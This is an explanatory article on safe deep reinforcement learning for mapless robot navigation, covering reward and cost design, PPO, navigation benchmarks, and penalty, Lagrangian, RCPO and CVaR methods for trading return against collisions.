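# Safe deep reinforcement learning for mapless robot navigation: the trade-off between return and violations, and how it is measured

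## What is mapless navigation, and how does a robot learn it?

Mapless navigation is the task of driving a robot to a goal without a map of its surroundings. The robot has only its own sensor readings and the goal's position relative to itself. Traditional planners for wheeled robots build a map with a laser scanner, locate the robot on it and compute a path across it. This works well when a reliable map exists, but *Reinforced Imitation* (Pfeiffer, Shukla and colleagues, 2018) points out that there may be none in search and rescue or in places that change quickly.

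Since about 2017, researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks to navigate without a map. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. "Deep" means that the program is a neural network with several layers. Training usually happens in simulation because a robot hits things before it learns to avoid them. The reward can also create a safety problem, since a network rewarded for arriving quickly may learn behaviour that causes collisions.

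### One robot, its sensors and its moves

The TurtleBot3 is a small wheeled research robot with a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, simulated one in a room four metres square, with obstacles and a randomly placed goal. At every step, their network received 11 laser distances, the distance to the goal, and the heading, which is the angle between the robot's direction and the direction to the goal. It then picked from a short fixed list of moves, each combining a forward speed and a turning speed.

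A companion study, *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023), widened the view to 21 laser readings around the full circle because some of the obstacles moved. The robot had six moves: go forward, turn left or right while rolling, turn left or right on the spot, or stand still. A tiny network, with two layers of 64 units and roughly 6,000 adjustable numbers, connected the 23 inputs to the six outputs. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (2022) uses an even sparser version of the task, with seven laser readings and three moves (forward, left, right).

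To shorten training, Marchesini and colleagues had the network choose from a fixed list of moves instead of setting the speeds directly. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) reports that such discrete controllers often outperform continuous ones at navigation, but the evidence cited comes from earlier work by Marchesini's own group. Other teams have used continuous speeds, both before and since.

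The harder limitation is that a few distances convey little about the robot's surroundings. Two different corridors can produce the same 13 numbers, and the robot cannot tell from a single scan whether an obstacle is approaching or stationary. The problem is called "partially observable" because the right move may depend on facts that the sensors do not pick up.

### State, policy, return and cost

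Researchers write the task down as a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made one step at a time:

$$(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $P$ the rule that produces the next state from the current state and action, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The navigation studies treat the sensor readings and goal position as the state, but these give only a partial view of the environment, so the Markov assumption holds only approximately.

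A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In these studies, the policy is the neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time (500 steps for Marchesini and colleagues), and in many set-ups it also ends at the first collision.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

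$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy generates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

Cost is a separate tally, kept for safety. At each step a signal $C(s_t, a_t)$ is 1 if something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, and the cost of an episode of length $T$ is the sum:

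$$C^{\pi} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t, a_t)$$

Some studies discount this sum in the same way as the return. Studies also differ in what they count as unsafe, so a cost figure is hard to interpret without knowing what triggers the cost. Marchesini and colleagues count collisions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated TurtleBot3, but its cost includes near misses. It adds one unit whenever the robot comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and ends the episode at 0.4 metres. A single crash can also add several units. Pfeiffer and colleagues noticed that their robot stayed in a crash state for four consecutive steps on average, so a cost of four in their experiments was typically one crash.

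### What PPO does

The two TurtleBot3 studies of 2023 mainly use a training algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to earlier methods that kept each change to the policy small.

PPO alternates between collecting data and updating the policy. First, the current policy drives the simulated robot while the program records what happens. Then, for each recorded action, the program estimates the advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's usual outcome from that state. A second network, the critic, estimates the usual outcome. The program adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. It goes over the same batch of records several times before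 collecting new ones with the updated policy.

Several passes over one batch can push a policy a long way on thin evidence. PPO guards against this by tracking the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each recorded action, and by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Suppose the old policy turned left in some state with probability 0.30, and the turn worked out well. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising that probability to 0.36 improves the objective, and raising it further gains nothing. If the turn had worked out badly, lowering the probability would improve the objective only until it reached 0.24. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the whole loss in the objective, so training can correct it.

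Clipping makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty on large changes. The second average was negative because training on one task ended with a policy far worse than random.

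PPO increases whatever reward the designer defines. The procedure itself doesn't refer to collisions, so how the robot behaves around obstacles depends on that reward.

### The reward, and a detour that does not pay

Marchesini and colleagues use a reward of a very common kind. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal at step $t$, then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot reaches the goal} \\ (d_{t-1} - d_t) - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

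The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. On every other step, its reward is how much closer it has just moved to the goal, minus a small penalty $\beta$ that encourages short routes. The distance term makes learning feasible, because a new policy moves almost at random and would seldom reach the goal by chance. When Pfeiffer and colleagues trained a network from scratch with a reward only for reaching the goal, its success rate stayed low, and it learned mostly to avoid collisions.

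Without discounting, the distance term sums to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever route the robot takes. A robot that detours around an obstacle loses some of this reward while it moves away from the goal, then regains it as it approaches. Only the step penalty gives a longer route to the same goal a lower return.

Suppose each step except the last subtracts 0.01 from the return, and the last step earns a reward of 1. An obstacle registers collisions but does not stop the robot or end the episode. One route goes through the obstacle, takes 40 steps and incurs 6 units of cost. Another goes around it, takes 60 steps and incurs no cost. Both routes bring the robot 1.90 units closer to the goal before the final step.

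| Route | Steps | Distance closed | Step charges | Goal reward | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the obstacle | 40 | 1.90 | −0.39 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 6 |
| Around the obstacle | 60 | 1.90 | −0.59 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 0 |

The safe route is only 20 steps longer, but it earns 0.20 less reward, so training on reward alone favours the route with the collisions. Discounting widens the gap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the goal reward shrinks to about 0.68 on the short route and 0.55 on the long one, and the combined gap from goal reward and step penalties grows to roughly 0.25.

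The policy in this example has found the higher return, as it was trained to do. Its six units of cost are recorded separately and don't affect the reward. To change the outcome, a designer has to include cost in training, either as a penalty subtracted from the reward or as a threshold that the policy must stay under.

### From 2017 to 2026

The approach goes back to *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017), who believed they were the first to use deep reinforcement learning for continuous control of a real robot of this kind in navigation. Their network took in ten laser readings from the front half-circle, the goal's relative position and the robot's previous velocity, and it output a turning speed and a forward speed of up to half a metre per second. A collision ended the episode with a negative reward. They trained the network for almost 20 hours with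 a version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which outputs a single action, whereas PPO outputs probabilities.

Tai and colleagues then put the network on a real Turtlebot in an office, with no further training, and it reached every target without a collision. A conventional planner restricted to the same ten readings got stuck in a narrow passage and needed human help. But a second network, which they had trained in a roomier simulated space, could not finish the task in the real world. The successful network also took more winding paths than a planner with a map and the full laser scan, which they thought might be because it had no memory of what it had just passed.

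A year later, Pfeiffer and colleagues worked on reducing training time. They compressed 1,080 laser readings to 36 by keeping the shortest distance in each group of 30, which loses detail but preserves the distance to the closest obstacle. A thousand rounds of reinforcement learning took around 50 hours. Training the network to imitate a conventional planner first cut the reinforcement learning needed for similar performance by about 80%. They also removed collisions from the reward and limited them with a separate constraint, which to their knowledge nobody had done for this task. The best policy with their own network design reached the goal in 79% of trials on two simulated maps it had never seen, and the simpler design of Tai and colleagues did better with the same training.

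Training had become much faster by 2026. *FlashNav* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulation and the learning together on one consumer graphics card. The four policies deployed on real robots took between 30 and 50 seconds to train, on average. FastDSAC, the algorithm that trained fastest, stores and reuses past experience, whereas PPO discards each batch. The sensor can now be a flat lidar, a 3D lidar or a depth camera, and the program measures clearance from the robot's actual outline instead of from the sensor. Actions are continuous speeds, including sideways motion for a humanoid. *RangeNav* (2026) uses 3D laser images and a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, the sort of memory that Tai and colleagues had suggested in 2017.

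The reward, however, has hardly changed. FlashNav's policies earn 10 for arriving, lose 10 for a collision, and otherwise earn twice the distance they close toward the goal. "Mapless" means that the policy takes no map as input, though the rest of the robot may well have one. For two of their four real robots, Wang and colleagues mapped the test rooms in advance and used the maps to locate the robot, and hence the goal relative to it. Tai and colleagues had also used standard localization software to track their robot's position.

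Each of the four robots completed all five of its trials among stationary obstacles, an encouraging result from a small sample. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues ran 300 simulated trials on BARN, a public benchmark of highly cluttered courses. Their policy reached the goal in 80.3% of trials and collided in 11.0%. A second version followed a route planned in advance, so it was not strictly mapless. It reached the goal in 94.0% of trials and still collided in 6.0%.

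## Why is mapless navigation a standard test for safe reinforcement learning?

Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep unsafe events rare while a policy earns a high return. Researchers need tasks in which they can count unsafe events and repeat the training many times. Navigation suits them because a simulator can easily detect a collision, and because the quickest route may run too close to an obstacle. Simulated robots also take little compute to run, and researchers can try the policies on small real ones. A network with a dozen or so inputs is also small enough for formal verification, which proves what the network does over a whole region of inputs instead of testing samples. Some of these advantages hold only in particular environments.

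### The main environments

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) did much to make mapless navigation a standard test for safe reinforcement learning. It is a suite of simulated tasks for measuring how well learning programs respect safety constraints during training. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move from simulators to the real world, where a mistake made while learning could hurt someone. That shift has not happened in robot navigation so far. The FlashNav policies of 2026, for example, learned entirely in simulation.

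A Safety Gym robot drives through a cluttered arena to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. In the goal task, a new goal appears each time the robot arrives. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes a large reward on arrival and a small one for progress. In *Safe CoR* (2024), the goal task has eight hazard areas, and the button task has five hazard areas and four moving obstacles. Entering a hazard area or hitting an obstacle counts as a violation.

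Later benchmarks built on this suite. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) kept its three robots, Point, Car and Doggo, and *GUARD* (2023) also started from the suite's code. Researchers change the settings, so comparing raw numbers can be misleading. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost threshold of 25. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses episodes of 400 longer steps and a threshold of 10. Both allow an average cost of 0.025 per step, even though the second threshold is much lower.

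Marchesini and colleagues designed their TurtleBot3 suite to train policies that could run directly on a real robot. The suite runs in the Unity game engine and borrows several features from Safety Gym. It has four training rooms, with either fixed or moving obstacles, and a larger test room with both. A moving obstacle can pass over the goal, so the robot has to learn to stand still until the goal is clear.

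Unity also hosts an aquatic version of the task. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) puts a drone on water with moving waves, defines rules for core behaviours, and measures how far trained policies violate them.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, built JaxNav for research on choosing training environments, not for safety research. It runs on graphics cards. It has no separate cost signal, but its reward subtracts 4 for a collision and 0.1 whenever a laser reading falls to 0.4 metres or less. Its test procedure is still useful for safety because it can reveal failures that an average over all maps can hide. The procedure samples 10,000 solvable maps, finds the small percentage on which a policy does worst, and runs the policy again on those. Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement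 Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, used a version of JaxNav with several robots.

The table compares these environments with the University of Texas benchmark, which uses a much denser laser scan.

| Environment | Obstacle area | Laser readings | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity, training | 4 × 4 m | 11 | Fixed boxes or moving cylinders |
| Unity, test | 6 × 6 m | 11 | Fixed and moving, in several shapes |
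| JaxNav | 11 × 11 m | 200 | Walls covering up to 60% of the map |
| Texas, static | 4.5 × 4.5 m | 720 | Dense fields of cylinders |
| Texas, random boxes | 13.5 × 13.5 m | 720 | 10 to 15 boxes moving at 1 to 1.5 m/s |
| Texas, moving walls | 4.5 × 4.5 m | 720 | Two long walls moving in opposite directions |

### The University of Texas benchmark

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues set four requirements for a learned navigation system: cope with incomplete sensor information, avoid collisions, learn from limited data, and work in places it has never seen. They tested techniques for each requirement on a simulated Jackal, a wheeled robot that had to cross an obstacle field on a 10-metre route. They took the static courses from BARN and kept 50 of its 300 for testing.

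Memory helped in just one designed case, where moving walls left a gap only while they were moving apart. A recurrent network given four observations raised success there from 67% to 82%. On static courses, a network that saw only the current scan reached the goal in 65% of trials and the best network with memory in 68%, a difference within the noise. Among randomly moving boxes, memory made no significant difference, because a robot that dodged whatever came close did about as well.

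Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the data needed for training by having the program learn a model of how its actions affect the world. After 100,000 recorded steps, the program succeeded in 13% of trials with plain training and in 8% or fewer with the model-based versions. Training on more courses had a clearer benefit, raising success on unseen courses from 43% with five training courses to 72% with 100, but the rate barely changed with 250.

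For safety, they compared plain training with three alternatives on the unseen static courses:

| Method | Success | Average time before a failure | Average time to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 65% | 8.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Separate collision cost ("Lagrangian") | 74% | 16.2 s | 8.6 s |
| Planning with a learned model | 70% | 55.7 s | 24.7 s |
| Dynamic Window Approach, a classical planner | 43% | 88.6 s | 38.5 s |

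Treating collisions as a separate cost raised success by nine percentage points and made successful trips about a second longer. Both this method and plain training succeeded about 90% of the time on the training courses, so the gain appeared only in new places. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safety term keeps the policy from fitting the training courses too closely. Plain training also reached 74% when it had 250 courses instead of 50, so more varied training may have the same effect. The label "Lagrangian" is loose here because the weight on cost was chosen by a search over values and stayed fixed during training, which makes the method closer to a penalty method.

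Xu and colleagues conclude that classical planners are still the safest, based on the time before a failure, which can be a timeout or a collision. This measure is a poor substitute for a collision count, because a robot that creeps along or stops will score well. Wang and colleagues reported collisions directly for FlashNav. The Dynamic Window Approach, a classical planner, collided in 37.0% of BARN trials, compared with 11.0% for their own policy without a planned route. The two experiments used different settings, so the second doesn't refute the first.

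### Easy to count, harder to choose

A simulator tracks the positions of the robot and the obstacles, so it can register a collision without human judgement. This is an advantage over tasks in which people have to decide what counts as harm. The drawback is that the collision signal is only 0 or 1. As Marchesini and colleagues point out, it doesn't indicate how risky the surrounding positions are, so the robot has to visit many unsafe states to learn where the danger is.

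Grading unsafe events by severity can backfire. Li and colleagues also trained simulated cars, and at first they gave collisions a higher cost than lesser offences. The cars learned to drive off the road, which had a lower cost, rather than to avoid crashes. Adding warning signals, such as the estimated time to a collision, sped up early learning but led to worse final policies. The version that worked best assigned the same cost to every kind of unsafe event.

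### What a collision does to the episode

In the Unity suite, an obstacle can be terminal or non-terminal. Suppose a box stands directly between the robot and its goal, and the robot drives into it.

When the robot hits a terminal box, the simulator records the collision and ends the episode. The robot loses any reward it could still have earned, including the goal reward, so the collision lowers the return even when the reward has no safety term.

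If the box is non-terminal, the lasers still detect it, but the robot can drive through it. When it does, the simulator records a collision and the episode continues. The robot keeps earning reward for getting closer to the goal, and it collects the full reward on arrival.

In the earlier example of the two routes, hitting the obstacle did not end the episode, and driving through it returned 2.51, against 2.31 for the detour. If a collision does end the episode, and the robot hits the obstacle on step 15 after moving 0.70 metres closer to the goal, with a penalty of 0.01 per step, the return is only 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. The detour is then much the better choice.

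Marchesini and colleagues regard non-terminal obstacles as the main challenge of their suite because crossing one can increase the robot's return. Terminal obstacles reduce the conflict between reward and safety but don't eliminate it. The newer benchmark *CRAX* (2026) offers both solid hazards and hazards the robot can pass through.

### Does every collision need a reset?

Most navigation studies end a training episode at the first collision and place the robot somewhere new. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with FlashNav's, argued in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* that this wastes experience. Early in training, a robot collides most often in difficult spots, so each reset takes it away from where it most needs practice.

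The robot instead had a collision budget. With a budget of two, the first collision leaves the robot where it is, with the same goal and obstacles, and the second triggers a reset. The obstacles are solid, so the robot cannot take a shortcut through them. Every collision also subtracts 10 points from the robot's reward. When the learning algorithm estimates future reward, it treats a collision as the end of the attempt, so later rewards cannot offset the penalty. If the next step is free of collisions, the program leaves it out of the training data so that the recovery doesn't count as normal driving.

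The team trained each version with ten random seeds, for 50,000 steps each, and tested it on 50 fixed tasks in which any collision meant failure. A budget of two raised final success from 93% to 96% in the training arena and from 74% to 80% in an unseen one. The larger gain was in training speed, as robots with this budget reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps in both arenas. The same pattern appeared in a second simulator that ran 512 environments in parallel.

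Larger budgets did worse. With a budget of 50, the robot succeeded less often than with immediate resets throughout training, probably because a stuck robot fills the training data with near-identical collisions. The team added a filter that discards a collision if the robot's heading has barely changed. With the filter set at three degrees, runs with a budget of 50 still produced 5,587 collisions, about 94% of which the filter discarded, compared with 231 collisions for a budget of two. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated cars. When episodes continued after an unsafe event, a car could sit off the road until time ran out, and the useless records severely hindered learning.

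A small budget thus looks like a good way to speed up training in simulation. The experiment doesn't measure a trade-off between return and violations, since the collision penalty stayed the same throughout. The budget of two did better in the team's trials on three real robots, but the team describes individual runs and reports no success rates.

### How often do reward and safety conflict?

The conflict between reward and cost is weaker in some navigation tasks than the usual account suggests. Li and colleagues measured it during exploration in Safety-Gymnasium. In states where the estimated cost exceeded the threshold, they checked whether the action change favoured by the combined objective would lower the expected reward or raise the expected cost. In the first 200,000 steps, such conflicts arose less than 10% of the time, and less than 2% in one box-pushing task. They attribute this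 to sparse obstacles and rare reward and cost signals.

This result concerns single decisions early in training, when the program's cost estimates were still too low. A robot may spend most of a trip in open space and face a real choice only during the few steps beside an obstacle, but those steps determine whether it collides. Fully trained policies can therefore still show a clear trade-off between return and violations. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two established methods earned higher returns than the proposed method but exceeded the cost threshold.

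Aquatic navigation provides a counterexample. In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (2025), Marzari, Trotti and colleagues reported that plain PPO reached the goal in 84.2% of trials and collided in 11.22%. With a safety penalty, success was 89.7% and collisions were close to zero. The success rates varied by several points, so the increase in success may be noise, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced success. Whether a navigation task tests the trade-off at all depends on its layout and on what happens after a collision.

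### Cheap simulation and small networks

Xu and colleagues needed about 100,000 hours of processor time for 120 training runs, each taking around eight hours on 100 processor cores. Simulators that run on graphics cards have since greatly reduced the computing resources such work needs. FlashNav's simulator can generate about 34,000 steps of experience per second for one robot on a single card, partly because it models only flat motion over a shared map. Detailed physics and realistic images would slow it down.

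Navigation tasks are quick enough to train on repeatedly, which gives better evidence because results in reinforcement learning vary from one random seed to the next. Li and colleagues trained every method ten times on the navigation tasks, but only once on the driving tasks, which took too long. Small robots also keep hardware trials affordable. Marchesini and colleagues provide a video of a successful run, but that doesn't establish how often the robot would collide.

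Formal verification is practical mainly for the smallest versions of the task. On the TurtleBot3 network, which has 13 inputs, a verification tool took an average of 2 minutes and 37 seconds to measure how often a policy broke a safety rule, while an estimate from random samples took about 0.05 seconds. Verification is fast enough to check a finished policy, but far too slow for a calculation that training repeats constantly. Its worst-case time can also grow very quickly with the size of the network, so it is less likely to be practical for a robot with 720 laser readings.

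### What the testbed leaves out

In a room four metres square, the goal is never more than 5.7 metres away. Good results there may not carry over to other layouts, let alone to a whole building. Policies trained on 250 layouts of the much denser Texas courses still did about 10 percentage points worse on new layouts. The Unity suite has only one unseen test room.

The sensors are also coarse. The Unity suite gives the robot only 11 laser readings. If these were spread evenly over the front half-circle, neighbouring beams would be about 30 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre and 60 at two metres, so a chair leg could fit between them. Boxes and cylinders are easier to detect because they are wide and have the same shape at every height. In Safety Gym, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) replaced the default sensor with one that gave more detail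 about the shapes of objects, because it found that a robot needed this detail to meet a strict cost threshold.

Simulated collisions also have no physical consequences. Scraping a box at walking pace and hitting it head-on can add the same unit of cost, and neither damages the robot or moves the box. If a collision doesn't end the episode, the robot can still reach the goal by a route that no real robot could take, so a policy's success count may include trips that would have ended at the first obstacle in a real room.

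## How do training methods weigh return against collisions?

The simplest way to make collisions count in training is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of cost. With a weight $w$ on cost, the robot trains on

$$r_t - w\,C(s_t, a_t)$$

In the earlier example, driving through the obstacle returned 2.51 with a cost of 6, and the detour returned 2.31 with no cost. The detour becomes the better choice once $6w$ exceeds 0.20, so the weight $w$ must be above about 0.033. Discounting raises this threshold somewhat.

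### When the penalty is too small or too large

A penalty weight just under 0.033 does not change the best policy. At 0.03, the route through the obstacle is still worth 2.33, compared with 2.31 for the route around it, so the best policy drives through the obstacle.

A very large weight makes learning harder. The detour has no cost, so the weight doesn't change its return, and a fully trained robot should still take it. But an untrained robot hits things. Suppose the weight is 1 and a clumsy trip incurs its six units of cost around the twentieth step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is nearly 5, which reduces the trip's return from about 1.9 to about −3. Standing still until time runs out loses only about 1. Standing still is therefore the better option until the robot finds the detour, but the robot has to move to find it.

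A penalty weight that suits one task may not suit another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the largest that kept the return above 75% of its level without a penalty. That weight was 30 when Safety Gym's Point robot drove to a goal, 10 when the Car robot did, and 1 in a third task.

A designer who tries several fixed weights may also find that none of them gives the desired cost. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used recorded data to train a simulated drone with each of five fixed weights. Under the strictest cost limit, the three smallest weights produced costs of about 18, 17 and 2.5 times the limit. The two largest produced no cost, and the paper describes such policies as sacrificing reward. A method that adjusted the weight during training ended with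 a cost of 0.23 times the limit.

### A threshold in place of a weight

The alternative is to state how much cost is acceptable and let training find the weight. A constrained Markov decision process is the standard model from the first section with a cost signal and a cost threshold $d$ added. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an episode. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that ordinary training can handle, by combining the two quantities with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

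$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ this is just a penalty, since the $\lambda d$ part is a constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The difference is that $\lambda$ moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". In Lagrangian PPO, often written PPO-Lagrangian or LPPO, each round of training goes as follows:

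1. The current policy drives the robot for a batch of episodes, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program averages the cost per episode, $\hat{J}_C$, and updates the multiplier with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

3. PPO updates the policy as usual, but uses the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage, which is how much more cost an action led to than the policy usually incurs from that state.

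Take the two routes again, with a threshold of 1, a step size of 0.002 and a multiplier of 0.030. The robot drives through the obstacle, so the average cost is 6, and the update gives

$$0.030 + 0.002 \times (6 - 1) = 0.040$$

That is above 0.033, so the detour is now the better route. If the policy switches at once, the average cost drops to 0, below the threshold, so the multiplier falls by 0.002 per round. After four rounds it reaches 0.032 and the robot goes back to driving through the obstacle. From then on, it repeats a cycle of one round of collisions and five rounds of detours. The cost averages exactly 1 over the cycle, which meets the threshold, although no single policy has a cost of 1.

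Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated excess of past rounds. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast cost is changing. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this version and the ordinary one on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposed another controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but tested it only in simulation.

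Oscillation matters most when the robot trains in the real world, where a violation during training is a real collision. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a mapless navigation robot 50 times with each of several methods. Although PPO-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, PPO's predecessor, both met their thresholds by the end, the robot was in violation of its constraint for 46% of training steps with the first and 64% with the second.

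Lagrangian methods nevertheless dominate safe reinforcement learning without a learned model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). They still need tuning. The documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used software library, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that setting the starting multiplier or step size too high can lead to low reward, while setting it too low can lead to violations. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) notes that results depend crucially on the multiplier and that there has been little evidence on how robust its automatic updates are.

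### The cost critic

The cost advantage in step 3 has to come from somewhere. Lagrangian PPO uses a cost critic, a second critic network that predicts how much cost the policy will run up from a given state onwards. It learns from each recorded step, by moving its prediction for state $s_t$ towards

$$C(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, V_C(s_{t+1})$$

which is the cost just incurred plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. A collision first raises the prediction for the state where it happened. Later updates carry the warning back to the states that led there, and this is how the robot can learn to turn before it reaches the obstacle.

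Rare collisions give the critic little to learn from. If one recorded step in 1,000 is a collision and the program trains on random batches of 256 steps, about 77% of the batches contain no collision. A critic that predicts zero everywhere makes almost no error on those batches. Collisions become even rarer as the policy improves.

The errors also tend to be underestimates of cost, which make dangerous actions look safe. Training favours actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only because the critic is wrong. In the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, Li and colleagues found that critics underestimated cost early in training, and that violations followed. They concluded that this bias, more than exploration, was the main bottleneck for constrained learning with sparse costs. Their own critics predict a distribution of future cost, and training uses a pessimistic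 estimate from it. The bias of those critics shrank towards zero during training, while the comparison methods were either too cautious or unstable.

Lagrangian PPO updates its multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes, so the multiplier keeps rising while the robot collides too often, even if the cost critic is inaccurate. But the method relies on the critic to determine which actions led to collisions, and a larger multiplier can't correct the critic's errors.

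### RCPO: one critic and a moving weight

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) removes the need for a separate cost critic. Like a penalty method, RCPO subtracts $\lambda C(s_t, a_t)$ from the reward at every step, and it trains a single critic on the result. It still adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ by comparing measured cost with the threshold. RCPO updates the multiplier most slowly, the policy faster and the critic fastest, so that the critic can keep up with a reward that changes whenever the multiplier does.

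"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" proves that its algorithm, RCPO, converges to a policy that meets the constraint, under certain assumptions. One strong assumption is that every policy that training can settle on when minimising the discounted penalty must satisfy the constraint. This assumption fails if the robot can get stuck with a policy that collides more often than the constraint allows.

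They then compared RCPO with fixed weights on six simulated walking and swimming robots that had to keep average motor torque below 25%. Four of the six show how differently the same weight can behave. Each cell gives torque, then reward:

| Robot | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547.1 |
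| Walker2d | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Ant | 16.6%, 1,012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1,031.5 |

With a weight of 0.1, Swimmer stayed over the limit and HalfCheetah earned no reward, but Walker2d did better than with RCPO, and Ant did about as well. RCPO never collapsed this way, but it ended slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, results that Tessler and colleagues call "near feasible".

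### Limiting the worst episodes

All these methods control average cost, which can be low even when a few episodes are very bad. For example, one policy might have a cost of 2 in each of ten episodes, while another has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 20 in the tenth. Both average 2, so both fall below a threshold of 3 on expected cost.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. At level $\alpha$ it covers the worst $1-\alpha$ share of them, so $\alpha = 0.9$ means the worst 10%. For the ten episodes, that is a single episode, and the CVaR is 2 for the first policy and 20 for the second. A threshold of 3 on CVaR rejects the second policy. He and colleagues use the general definition

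$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) = \min_{u}\left\{ u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(C^\pi - u,\, 0)\bigr] \right\}$$

The minimizing value of $u$ is the cutoff where the worst episodes begin. The formula is useful in training because a program can adjust $u$ along with the other parameters instead of sorting episodes to find the cutoff.

Whether the first policy is safer depends on what a unit of cost represents. If it is a step spent within half a metre of an obstacle, the first policy's two steps per trip may be harmless, while the second's twenty in one trip suggest that the robot was in trouble. If it is a collision, the first policy collides on every trip and the second on one in ten, so many people would choose the second.

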